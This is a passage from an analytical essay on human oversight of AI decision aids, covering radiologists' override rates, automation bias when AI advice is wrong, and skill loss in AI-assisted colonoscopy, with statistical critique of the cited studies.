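| Half false, half real | 150 | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| 300 at random | 36 | 264 | 264 | 528 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 300 | 300 |

The first three rows have the same override rate, but their errors range from 0 to 528. If both kinds of error count equally, rejecting flags is better than accepting them all only when more than half of the rejections are right. A missed clot is usually worse than an unnecessary course of blood thinners, so a hospital should expect well over half to be right.

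The fall from 30% to 12% is just as ambiguous. With 2,500 flags a year, the radiologists rejected 750 in the first year and 300 later. If 300 flags were false in both years, they must have dismissed at least 450 real clots in the first year, and may since have learned to dismiss none. If 750 flags were false in both years, they may have caught every false flag at first, but they now accept at least 450. The override log would have the same totals in both cases, so telling them apart requires an independent judgment of which flags were false, which a wrong-advice test provides.

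### Patients who had a second scan

The study's records contain no such judgment, but of the 35,896 patients whose first scan involved the AI, 1,375 had another scan within 30 days. Going by the published percentages, these included only 26 patients whose radiologist had rejected a flag and 48 whose radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged.

On the second scan, the radiologist and the AI agreed that 17 of the 26 patients had no clot and that eight had one. In the remaining case, only the radiologist found a clot. With so few patients, the underlying share with an agreed clot could be anywhere from about 17% to 50%. Doctors also chose whom to scan again, presumably because those patients were still ill, and some clots may have formed after the first scan. These results therefore don't establish a success rate of about two-thirds for rejections.

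In 26 of the 48 cases (54%), the radiologist and the AI agreed on the second scan that there was no clot. This could follow either a mistaken first diagnosis or a correct one, because a clot can dissolve during treatment. Even when the radiologist and the AI had both found a clot on the first scan, they both found one again only 36% of the time. In another 15 of the 48 cases, the radiologist diagnosed a clot against the AI's advice both times. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues take this as a sign of independent judgment, which is plausible, though the first report may have influenced the second reading.

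### Differences between radiologists

Even after five years, some radiologists rejected about half of the AI's flags, while others accepted almost all of them. The median rejection rate fell from around 20% to zero. Among the radiologists who disagreed most (the 95th percentile), it fell from about 65% to 30% by the second year, then rose to about 50% by the fifth. The researchers suggest that some radiologists may have deferred too much at first and later relied more on their own judgment again.

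Part of this spread is probably chance. The median radiologist read about five of these scans a month and would have seen about seven flags a year. If every radiologist had the same 12% probability of rejecting any flag, about 41% of them would reject none of the seven and 20% would reject two or more, a rate of at least 29%. The 44 least active radiologists read 300 scans between them over the whole AI period, which would contain about 32 flags, fewer than one each on average.

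Female radiologists rejected 11.6% of the AI's flags on average and male radiologists 18.0%. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.037), but it was one of several comparisons, so it could easily be a coincidence. Years of experience had no clear relation to the rejection rate. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, experienced readers were better at resisting wrong suggestions. The two findings are compatible, because experienced radiologists could reject as many flags as their juniors but choose them more accurately. The rejection rate also did not differ significantly between day shifts (18.5%) and night shifts (15.4%), though tired radiologists might still reject the wrong flags.

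The software also recorded how often each radiologist moved the mouse over an alert to view the AI's evidence. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues divided the radiologists into four groups by this measure of engagement.

| Share of alerts viewed | Share of flags rejected |
|---|---|
| 8% | 19.1% |
| 18% | 12.3% |
| 26% | 9.1% |
| 45% | 19.2% |

They suggest that the first group bypassed the AI and relied on their own reading, while the last group examined its evidence closely and found reasons to reject it. The third group may have used the tool for confirmation, which they call a possible "sweet spot".

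If so, it is a sweet spot for agreement, which could come from good judgment or from deference. The measure of engagement is also crude. A radiologist can study the whole scan without touching the alert, and the log records every view as one minute long, so a glance and a careful look appear the same. Still, the measure shows that two groups with the same override rate can work in very different ways.

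### Workload and deaths

The average radiologist read 5.3 of these scans a month before the AI and 10.4 afterwards, while the time from a doctor's order to the diagnosis stayed close to 3.6 hours. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues see this as a sign that the AI may have improved the workflow without rushing decisions.

However, the order-to-diagnosis time is a poor measure of how carefully anyone read the scan, because it also includes the wait for the scanner. If a radiologist cut her reading time from ten minutes to five, the total would fall by only about 2%. Ten scans a month are also a small part of most radiologists' work, so the increase is weak evidence of how busy they were. It may have had little to do with the AI, since demand for the scans was growing and fewer radiologists were reading them. AuntMinnie's *ARRS*, a report from a radiology conference in April 2026, describes a Yale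 study in which AI triage improved neither turnaround time nor length of stay for these patients.

According to the study's abstract, mortality did not change, but the share of patients who died within 30 days rose from 4.34% to 5.13%. This increase of 0.79 percentage points is more than five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The one-year rate rose only slightly, from 11.71% to 11.84%. These figures are not good evidence that the AI caused deaths, because the later period included the Covid-19 pandemic and the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%.

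A hospital's death rate would not reveal poor oversight either, even if radiologists regularly dismissed real clots. Radiologists rejected an AI flag in 1.7% of scans. Suppose a third of those rejections were wrong, and each error raised the patient's risk of death by 20 percentage points, roughly the difference between treated and untreated clots. Mortality among all scanned patients would rise by about 0.12 points, which is less than the standard error of 0.15.

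### Who was right at Northwell

Unlike the first study, one at Northwell Health, a hospital network in New York, had thoracic radiologists review every case in which the AI and the original radiologist disagreed. It covered 32,501 scans from September 2021 to February 2023 and used a tool made by the company Aidoc. The radiologist and the AI agreed in 97.8% of cases.

News coverage gives different figures for how often the radiologist was right when the two disagreed. Carey's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* reported on a conference presentation in December 2024, in which the radiologist was right in 545 of 708 disagreements (77%) and the AI in the other 163. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* puts the radiologists' figure at nearly nine in ten.

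The second figure comes from the final version of the same study, published in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) reports that the reviewers sided with the radiologist in 88.7% of disagreements and with the AI in 11.3%. The published figure should replace the earlier one. Agreement on flagged scans also changed between the two versions, from 91.5% to 93.75%, which suggests that the team reclassified some scans as well as revising its verdicts on disputed ones.

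The published study also reports the two kinds of disagreement separately. Reviewers agreed with radiologists on 85.6% of the flags they rejected and on 89.8% of their diagnoses of clots that the AI had not flagged. The published percentages imply roughly 175 rejected flags, about 25 of which were real clots, and about 540 added diagnoses, about 485 of which were correct. If nearly all the accepted flags were real, a radiologist who rejected flags at random would have been right only about 5% of the time, so these radiologists were clearly choosing well which flags to reject.

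However, the reviewers looked only at disagreements. If a radiologist accepted a false flag, or missed a clot because the AI hadn't flagged it, the case counted as agreement and nobody checked it. Those are the errors that automation bias produces. The radiologists' reported sensitivity of 99.2% also leaves out any clot that both they and the AI missed. AuntMinnie's *Large study finds benefit for AI in acute pulmonary embolism* quotes the researchers as saying that radiologists knew the AI's answer before they interpreted the scan, so the study cannot show how many clots they would have missed without it.

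Northwell's success rate also cannot be used to estimate how many of the roughly 940 rejected flags in the first study were real clots. It would give about 135, but the rate can differ greatly between studies. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, which covered 3,316 patients, found almost the reverse of Northwell's result. The AI detected 60 clots that radiologists had failed to report and raised only two false alarms, so a flag that contradicted the radiologist's report was nearly always right. Most of the 60 clots were in the smallest branches of the arteries, where they are easiest to miss.

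### What an override rate can be used for

The World Economic Forum article says that Northwell's radiologists overrode the AI in about 2% of cases. That is a share of all scans, most of which had no clot and gave little cause for disagreement. The radiologists rejected about 6% of the AI's flags. At the first health system, the figures were 3.3% of all scans and 16% of flags. Comparing hospitals requires knowing whether a rate is a share of all scans or only of flagged ones, and separating rejected flags from added diagnoses.

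The task affects the rate of disagreement even more. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* compared an AI's output with radiologists' reports on 650 scans and found some disagreement in 84% of them, partly because they had to match on the number, size and location of the nodules. A specialist sided with the original report in all but two of the disputed cases, so a manager would have been wrong to blame the disagreement on stubborn radiologists.

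An override rate is more useful for showing where and when to investigate. *Sociodemographic Disparities in Diagnostic Discordance Between Radiologists and a Commercial AI Algorithm*, a later analysis of Northwell's scans by Williams, Gandomi and colleagues, found that the odds of disagreement fell by about 8% per quarter, or nearly 40% over the 21 months studied, so the decline at the first health system was not unique. They also found that disagreement was more common for patients over 65 and for Black patients. They attribute these differences to the algorithm, but the disagreement rate alone cannot rule out that the radiologists were reading some patients' scans less accurately.

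A hospital whose override rate falls could first check whether newcomers reject more flags than colleagues who have used the tool for years. A difference might indicate habituation, whereas similar rates would suggest a cause in the software, the patients or the department's habits. To find out whether the AI or the radiologists were right, the hospital could have radiologists who cannot see the AI's answer reread a random sample of scans every few months, including scans on which the AI and the first radiologist agreed. If 5% of accepted flags are false, rereading 200 of them should turn up about ten false flags, and finding 30 in a later sample of the same size would be a clear warning. Finding clots that both the AI and the radiologist missed would take far more rereading, because they are scattered among the roughly nine in ten scans that the AI did not flag.

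## What operators do when the advice is wrong

Once a hospital knows which of its AI's answers were wrong, it can run a wrong-advice test, which compares how radiologists treated those answers with how they treated the right ones. The test has to include both because someone who controls a decision treats good and bad advice differently.

Two rates summarise the result: the share of wrong advice the operator rejects (W) and the share of right advice she accepts (R). Suppose two hospital pharmacists each review 1,000 dose recommendations from software, of which 100 are wrong. Each pharmacist rejects 100 recommendations.

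| | Wrong doses rejected | Right doses rejected | W | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pharmacist | 90 of 100 | 10 of 900 | 90% | 99% |
| Second pharmacist | 10 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 10% | 90% |

Both pharmacists have an override rate of 10%, but the second rejects correct and incorrect doses at the same rate, so her reviews don't separate safe doses from dangerous ones. W + R − 1 measures that separation. It is 0.89 for the first pharmacist and 0 for the second, and it is also 0 for anyone who accepts or rejects everything.

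If q is the share of advice that is wrong, the override rate combines W and R as follows:

override rate = qW + (1 − q)(1 − R)

W alone does not show how the advice affected the operator's decisions. A pharmacist who rejects 60% of the software's wrong doses might have caught 90% of them without the software, or only 30%. To find out, researchers need her decisions on the same cases without the software.

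### Mammograms that an AI misread

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), a breast screening study published in *Radiology* in July, made that comparison. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 mammograms while cameras tracked their eyes. They first read the cases without AI. Six weeks later they read them again with a commercial AI, which marked any region that it scored at 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion.

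The researchers chose cases so that the AI would be wrong on nearly half. It had missed the cancer in 14 cases and marked something as suspicious in 14 healthy women. It was right in the other 32.

| Cases the AI got wrong | Readers right without the AI (median) | Readers right with the AI (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 cancers that it missed | 71% | 39% |
| 14 healthy women whom it marked | 21% | 39% |

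Readers resisted the AI's two kinds of error equally often, but the effects were opposite. The median reader found ten of the 14 cancers working alone, but five or six with the AI. The median reader did better with the AI than without it among the healthy women, even though its marks were wrong.

In AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers called back fewer women for more tests when they used the AI, by 32 percentage points where it had missed a cancer and by 18 where it had marked a healthy woman. One healthy woman's mammogram suggests a reason for the second drop. The AI marked three regions, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers would have called her back when they worked alone, but only two would have with the AI. Such low scores may have reassured them, in which case the advice was wrong by the researchers' definition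 but still useful. Another possibility is that the AI made readers more reluctant to call anyone back, since callbacks fell in both groups.

When the AI had missed a cancer, readers' gaze also settled on fewer points per second (0.44, down from 0.47). Taib and colleagues, quoted in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), attribute the missed cancers to reduced search effort. But this rate fell by only about 6%, while the number of cancers found fell by nearly half, so readers may also have looked at some cancers and decided they were harmless. Everyone read without the AI first, so familiarity with the images could have affected the second round. However, the eye movements changed only where the AI was wrong, which makes that explanation less likely.

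A missed cancer usually harms a patient far more than an unnecessary follow-up test. Taib and colleagues therefore suggest that suppliers concentrate on reducing the AI's misses, since readers can dismiss false marks. But a more sensitive setting produces more marks, and cases with four or more marks took a median of 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 seconds for cases with none.

Experience seems to protect readers better against false alarms than against omissions. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only seven with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable either way. Each group had only three readers,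 but the result fits the mammography study, in which experienced readers coped with false marks but still missed cancers that the AI had not marked.

Having readers form their own view first did little to protect them from wrong advice in a test reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. The six radiologists did not know that researchers had altered 30% of the AI's advice. When they saw the advice first, they followed it in 65 of 180 altered cases (36%). When they saw it after their own reading, they abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 (34%). Adding explanations to the AI's output roughly halved both rates.

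### Physicians with a flawed chatbot

A physician who uses a chatbot can choose whether to ask for its advice. In summer 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically.

Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual medical references. Half received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients. Three doctors graded the answers on the proposed diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps, without knowing which group each physician was in. According to NEJM Clinician's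 *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of each group consulted the chatbot.

Physicians given sound advice scored an average of 84.9%, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). Physicians given sound advice ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given flawed advice.

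These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's cases came with sound advice. If those physicians did as well as the first group when the advice was sound, they must have reached the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases where it was wrong.

The trial had no group without the chatbot, so it is hard to tell how much harm the errors did. If the physicians would have diagnosed 62% of those patients correctly on their own, they missed only the help that good advice would have given them. If they would have diagnosed 80% correctly, the errors misled them in nearly one case in five. The trial also cannot show whether the course helped, since everyone had taken it. It does show that trained physicians were still vulnerable to wrong advice, much as the recruiters and bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment kept following an AI after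 a warning about its bias.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested a remedy in a follow-up trial. It gave 72 trained physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw the chatbot's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, a traffic light with a numerical rating of the advice. The researchers obtained this rating by averaging the judgments of three language models from different families. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though the confidence interval was wide (1.4 to 13.9).

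The traffic light gives a physician evidence that does not come from the chatbot. B. had no such separate evidence when he approved Lavender's targets. But the light is also a second decision aid. If all the models share a misconception, it may show green for a wrong diagnosis, and a physician who has learned to rely on it may check less than before. A study could test this risk by planting errors in the traffic light too.

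### A fault at a child-welfare hotline

These tests used old scans and invented patients, so wrong answers harmed nobody. An accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to study wrong advice in real work.

Staff at Allegheny County's hotline decide whether a call about possible child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records to predict whether the authorities will remove a child from home and whether someone will report the child again. It displays the highest prediction for any child in the family as a score from 1 to 20. If the removal score is 18 or more, the tool labels the call "mandatory", and staff need a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

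For some time, a fault made database queries return zeros instead of the recorded values, so some of the scores staff saw were too low or too high. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores staff should have seen and compared them with what staff did. The data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the tool was introduced.

Staff investigated 66% of the calls the tool labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. The 66% includes the mistaken labels, so the difference between right and wrong labels was larger than nine points. Staff still followed a wrong label more often than not, though some of those calls may have deserved an investigation anyway, since staff investigated about 45% of all calls.

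Staff did better when the score was too low. Among calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and around 30% of the others. They investigated calls that should have been marked for mandatory investigation about equally often whatever the screen displayed, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low. The results of the visits support these decisions. When staff investigated a call in the 11-to-15 range whose score was too low, the agency accepted the family for services more than half the time, compared with 15% for other calls in that range.

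This is the opposite of the mammography result, in which readers were worst at noticing what the AI had missed. De-Arteaga and colleagues point to the staff's other sources of information, since they had heard the caller and could open the original records, which were correct even when the score was not. The staff had also learned the job before the tool existed. A newcomer trained with the score on the screen might not do as well, and De-Arteaga and colleagues leave that question open.

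The study counts a score as wrong if it differs from the one the tool should have displayed. But a correctly calculated score can also be wrong about a family, and the fault provides no evidence of how staff handled errors of that kind.

A later study, *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), found that the Allegheny tool on its own would have produced a larger racial disparity in decisions than the staff did when using it. The main findings held when the researchers repeated the analysis with updated data from the county. The staff therefore changed the outcome, but a smaller disparity does not by itself show which individual decisions were right.

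*Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection that randomised, by family, whether workers could see an algorithm's score. Access to the score reduced harm to children and narrowed racial disparities. Workers' discussions also shifted towards matters that complemented the information in the tool, which suggests that they were not simply copying the score. The experiment is strong evidence that people and an algorithm can work well together, but it does not show how workers would respond to a faulty score, because it compared having the tool with not having it.

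### Planting errors in live work

De-Arteaga and colleagues consider it unethical to run a randomised trial that shows hotline staff wrong scores, because a worker who believed a false low score might leave a child in danger. A hospital running a similar trial could reduce the risk of harm by revealing each planted error as soon as the operator commits to a decision and before anyone acts on it. But the operator would still have spent time on the false case, and a patient could be hurt if the procedure failed.

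Waiting for natural errors avoids that risk but takes a long time. In Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Wolfe, a Harvard professor of ophthalmology and radiology, puts the prevalence of cancer in North American breast screening at about 0.4%. At that rate, about 40 of every 10,000 women screened would have cancer. If the AI missed a tenth of those cancers, a reader would have about four chances to catch an omission.

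Because nearly all scans in a clinic are normal, researchers fill their test sets with cancers, but that can change how people search. Wolfe notes that readers miss more targets when targets are rarer. In the study by Taib and colleagues, 40 of the 60 women had cancer, so readers had good reason to keep looking. In a clinic, they might miss even more of the cancers that the AI leaves unmarked.

People may also behave differently because they know they are in a study. Someone reading test images may take less care because no patient is at risk, while someone who expects trick cases may check more carefully than usual. Whether they believe the AI's results will be kept on file could also matter. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, falsified the AI's result for 12 of 90 chest X-rays and varied whether their six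 radiologists believed the AI results would be kept.

Airport security deals with all three problems by testing screeners continuously. In a method called threat image projection, software inserts a fictional weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, a message reveals that it was fictional. If she lets the bag through, a message shows her what she missed. Missing a fictional item puts nobody in danger. Screeners know that such images will appear but not when, so they cannot distinguish a test from an ordinary shift.

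The method also produces enough data to judge one person, if that person handles many cases. If a screener detects 14 of 20 fictional threats, her true detection rate could be from 46% to 88%. If she detects 70 of 100, the range narrows to between 60% and 79%. If she views 600 bags a shift and one in 100 contains a fictional threat, she would see 100 fictional threats in 17 shifts. A radiologist who reads 50 scans a day, one in 200 with a planted error, would need 400 working days to see 100 errors, and his habits might change in that time.

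It is hard to establish whether the method makes flights safer, because real bombs are far too rare to compare with the fictional ones. Laboratory work gives some reason to expect a benefit. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* found that people missed fewer rare targets when experimenters gave them invented but plausible figures for their own errors. Fictional threats also give screeners feedback on their misses, and that feedback is true. But screeners may score well partly because they recognize images they have seen before or notice small flaws in how the software blends them into a bag, and neither would help them find a real bomb.

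Threat image projection tests how well a screener searches. It tests the response to wrong advice only if the scanner also marks suspicious objects automatically and leaves some of the fictional threats unmarked. A hospital could run a similar test by adding old scans with known bleeds to a radiologist's list, displaying them as if the AI had found nothing, and telling her about the bleeds when she signs the report. The hospital would also have to include scans that the AI read correctly, or a radiologist who distrusted everything would get a perfect score.

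### When review makes decisions worse

As with the flagged lung scans, review improves accuracy only if more than half of the rejections are right. For yes-or-no decisions, the share of right answers is 1 − q for the aid alone and (1 − q)R + qW after review, where q is the share of cases in which the aid is wrong, R is the share of right advice that operators accept, and W is the share of wrong advice that they reject.

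Suppose a reviewer rejects 60% of wrong advice and accepts 95% of right advice. If the aid is right 90% of the time, her review raises accuracy from 90% to 91.5%. If the aid improves to 98% and she behaves as before, her review lowers accuracy from 98% to 94.3%, because she now rejects about four right answers for every wrong one she corrects. To match the accuracy of the better aid alone, she would have to accept 98.8% of its right answers.

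A meta-analysis of 106 studies (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), cited in *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), found that people working with AI did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an early trial with a language model, found that the model alone outscored physicians, whether or not they could use it. One proposed explanation was that the physicians had little practice writing prompts.

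The meta-analysis uses a demanding standard, since a radiologist and an AI can together do worse than the AI alone and still do better than the radiologist alone. Its result is also an average, so it is not enough to decide whether a particular team should keep its reviewer. A comparison on ordinary cases also leaves out much of what reviewers are for. For example, an evaluation of the Allegheny tool with correct inputs would not have measured the value of staff who noticed when the inputs were wrong.

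Chatrath and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Scale AI, propose to put the reviewers' performance into the calculation. In their framework, Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY), an AI agent completes a task and states its confidence. The organisation accepts the answer if the confidence is above a threshold and otherwise sends it to a person. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

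reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the AI's accuracy on those cases, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end with the right answer. The organisation must either measure h or declare it as an assumption. It then looks for the cheapest threshold that meets its target and tests that threshold on new cases.

They tested this with 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records, such as checking whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a CT scan. No people reviewed the cases, and they assumed that h was 90%. Under that assumption, one system, based on Claude Sonnet 5, would meet a target of 76% reliability if people reviewed 29.6% of the cases. A system based on GPT-5.4 was almost as accurate on its own but would need people to review 39.2%, because its confidence was less useful for predicting its mistakes.

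Whether some systems qualify depends heavily on the assumption that h is 90%. Chatrath and colleagues calculated the lowest value of h at which each system would still meet the target. Among the qualifying systems that left some cases unreviewed, it ranged from 66% to 89%. A system at 89% would no longer qualify if reviewers were only slightly worse than assumed.

The 90% figure also doesn't show how well reviewers would have to resist wrong advice. The published figures imply that the Sonnet system was right in a little under half of the cases it passed on. If reviewers accepted 98% of its right answers, they would have to correct about 83% of its wrong ones to reach 90% overall. The physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues managed perhaps 62% with flawed advice, and the mammogram readers 39%. Their tasks were different, and the audits would meet the modest target of 76% if reviewers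 corrected only about 42% of the wrong answers. Still, the comparison shows why an organisation should measure h with the reviewers who will do the work.

Reviewers also receive the cases that are hardest for the AI, so their success on a random sample may not predict their success on these cases. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that changing the threshold changes the mix of cases and could also change h. They call for new tests when the AI or the work changes, but leave the design of monitoring after deployment to others.

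## Colonoscopy without the AI, and a trial design for effects that change with use

A wrong-advice test measures what operators do while the aid is running, but control also depends on what they can do without it. A radiologist can notice that an AI has missed a bleed only if she can still find bleeds herself, and she has to work alone when the software fails. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the computer scientist Catherine Menon mentions cyber-attacks as one way a hospital could suddenly lose its AI. If skills fade from lack of use, as Bainbridge argued, the radiologist's results could look excellent until she has to work without the AI.

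A removal test measures how well operators decide after losing the aid. Passing it is not enough for control, because operators may have the skill but not use it when they have the aid. When using the AI, the breast screening readers studied by Taib and colleagues missed cancers that they could find on their own. An operator who has lost the skill is worse off, because she has no judgment of her own to compare with the aid's.

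Colonoscopy is well suited to removal tests. The doctor, an endoscopist, passes a flexible camera through the patient's colon to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention. AI tools mark suspicious growths on the live video, and in a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials they raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points.

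### The fall in detection at four Polish centres

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI in colonoscopy in November and December 2021. The centres were in a trial that switched the AI on or off automatically according to the date. Doctors therefore still did some colonoscopies without it, and the researchers could compare these with colonoscopies from before its introduction.

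The comparison covers about three months before and three months after the AI arrived, from September 2021 to March 2022. It leaves out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the arrival, to give the doctors time to get used to the AI. Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

| | Colonoscopies | Share with at least one adenoma found |
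|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

After doctors began using the AI, their adenoma detection rate in colonoscopies without it fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. That would mean finding adenomas in about 60 fewer of every 1,000 patients. Their detection rate was higher with the AI than without it, but no higher than before they had it.

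The fall seems to have been mainly in the less dangerous growths. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are larger or more abnormal, hardly changed (0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after), and doctors found six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out a fall in the detection of advanced adenomas or cancers.

The fall was also uneven across centres. Detection dropped by 12.1 points at the centre with the highest starting rate (39.7%) and by 8.4 points at the next highest. Calculated from the published counts, the falls at the other two centres were only about 4 points and 1 point. Budzyń and colleagues point out that this could be regression to the mean, since a centre that has had an unusually good three months will probably do less well in the next three. The overall result also depends heavily on a few doctors. Detection fell from 37.5% to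 22.4% among the five female endoscopists, but only from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, a change small enough to be chance.

### What else could have caused the fall

The study has no comparison group of doctors who worked during the same months without ever using AI. Other changes that winter could therefore have lowered detection, and *Augmentation or erosion?* lists time trends, seasonal variation and a different mix of patients as possible explanations.

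Workload is the most obvious candidate explanation. Venet Osmani, another of the experts quoted by the Science Media Centre, notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 and suggests that doctors may have been rushed or tired. But these figures cover only diagnostic colonoscopies. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The doctors' total workload may therefore have risen much less than the number of diagnostic colonoscopies.

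The suspension could also have affected the results if patients from the waiting list had fewer adenomas to find. The median age fell from 62 to 59, which would lower detection, but the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. However, the researchers could not adjust for unrecorded differences between patients, and they did not know why 37% of the patients had been referred.

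Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose their skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues use similar reasoning to defend their own study, arguing that such experienced doctors would hardly have changed in so short a time for unrelated reasons. But if skill is that stable, it is also surprising that three months of part-time AI use could reduce it.

A change of habit would explain a quick fall better than a loss of skill. In an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues, endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the image when they used AI. Levartovsky and Kopylov, two gastroenterologists who wrote to the journal about the Polish study, take this to mean that doctors wait for the software's marks instead of searching systematically. Doctors who carried that habit over to days without the AI would miss adenomas they still knew how to recognise.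 This is no better for the patient, but a doctor can correct a habit much faster than she can rebuild a skill. Records of how long each doctor spent inspecting the colon would have helped to distinguish a change of habit from a loss of skill, but the Polish study had none.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in another letter published under the study's title, suggest that doctors may simply have moved their effort elsewhere. They call this skill reallocation. When a tool reliably spots growths, a doctor might watch each frame less closely and take more care to expose the whole lining of the colon. They consider this harmless as long as the hospital preserves the skills it needs when the AI is absent or wrong. To do that, they recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate records of performance with and without it. The explanation is plausible, but a doctor who exposed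 more of the lining should have found more of something, and the Polish results show no such gain.

In a published reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their work "hypothesis-generating" and ask for trials with better control conditions. That description is fair, because the study is good evidence that detection without the AI fell but weak evidence that the AI caused the decline.

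### Later studies in Japan and Norway

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no such decline over three years at one Japanese centre, which had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. The study matched 2,356 colonoscopies done with the AI to 2,356 similar ones done without it. It included 53 endoscopists, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI arrived continued to improve in the rooms without it, and the others showed no significant change.

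The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomed this as reassuring, but noted that the study covered a single centre and that some of its authors had developed the AI. The editorial also contrasted the result with a decline in Poland "especially among less experienced endoscopists", which is a mistake, because all the Polish endoscopists were experienced.

Like the Polish study, the Japanese study has no comparison group of colleagues who never used the AI, but here that weakness could hide a loss. Doctors may improve over three years by doing more colonoscopies, so their unaided results could still rise even if the AI slowed that improvement.

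Counting adenomas may also miss differences in the most serious growths. The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) notes that in the Japanese data, doctors without the AI found more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. It suggests that the AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. But the centre did not assign patients at random, and doctors seldom overlook a large cancer with or without help, so the two patient groups may have differed despite the matching.

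A Norwegian trial came closer to a true removal test. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists at three clinics through a period before AI, a period with it and a period after its removal. Their measure was the share of 5,013 colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. (Polyps include adenomas and other growths.)

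| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point. The inexperienced group's apparent rise from 31.9% to 36.3% almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between endoscopists. The three endoscopists who had found the fewest polyps at the start did only 56 of the group's 476 colonoscopies in the last period, which raised the group's average.

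Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may be compatible. The researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work while those doctors were still using the AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A habit of waiting for the AI might fade once doctors stop using it.

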